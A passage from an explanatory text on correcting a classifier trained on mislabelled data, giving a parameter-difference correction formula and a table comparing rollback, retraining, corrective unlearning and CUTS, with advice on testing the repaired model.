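2. Subtract the original model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from the copy's. The difference represents the direction of the mistake.
3. Move the original model in the opposite direction.

In symbols, if θ is the original model's parameters and θ′ the copy's, the corrected model is

θ − α × (θ′ − θ)

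where α controls the size of the correction. If it's too small, some of the mistake will remain. If it's too large, the model may start to label goods "faulty" when the customer had simply opened them. The shop would also have to know what kind of mistake it was looking for, which an audit might not reveal.

| Repair | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a saved version | a version from before the bad data | loses later improvements |
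| Retrain without the bad items | the training data, and nearly all the bad items identified | expensive, and keeps any errors nobody found |
| Corrective unlearning | a representative sample of the bad items | may leave part of the error or damage correct behaviour |
| CUTS | new examples of the same kind of error | works only on a kind of error that somebody has recognised |

Retraining is the better choice when the records identify nearly all the bad data and the developers can afford it. Unlearning is more useful when the records are poor, or as a temporary correction while the developers prepare a clean dataset. In either case, they should test the repaired model on items with trusted labels, including the affected kind, such as faulty goods in opened boxes, and similar items that the old model labelled correctly. The old model's labels are also derived entries, so the shop has to recheck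 them before training another model on them.
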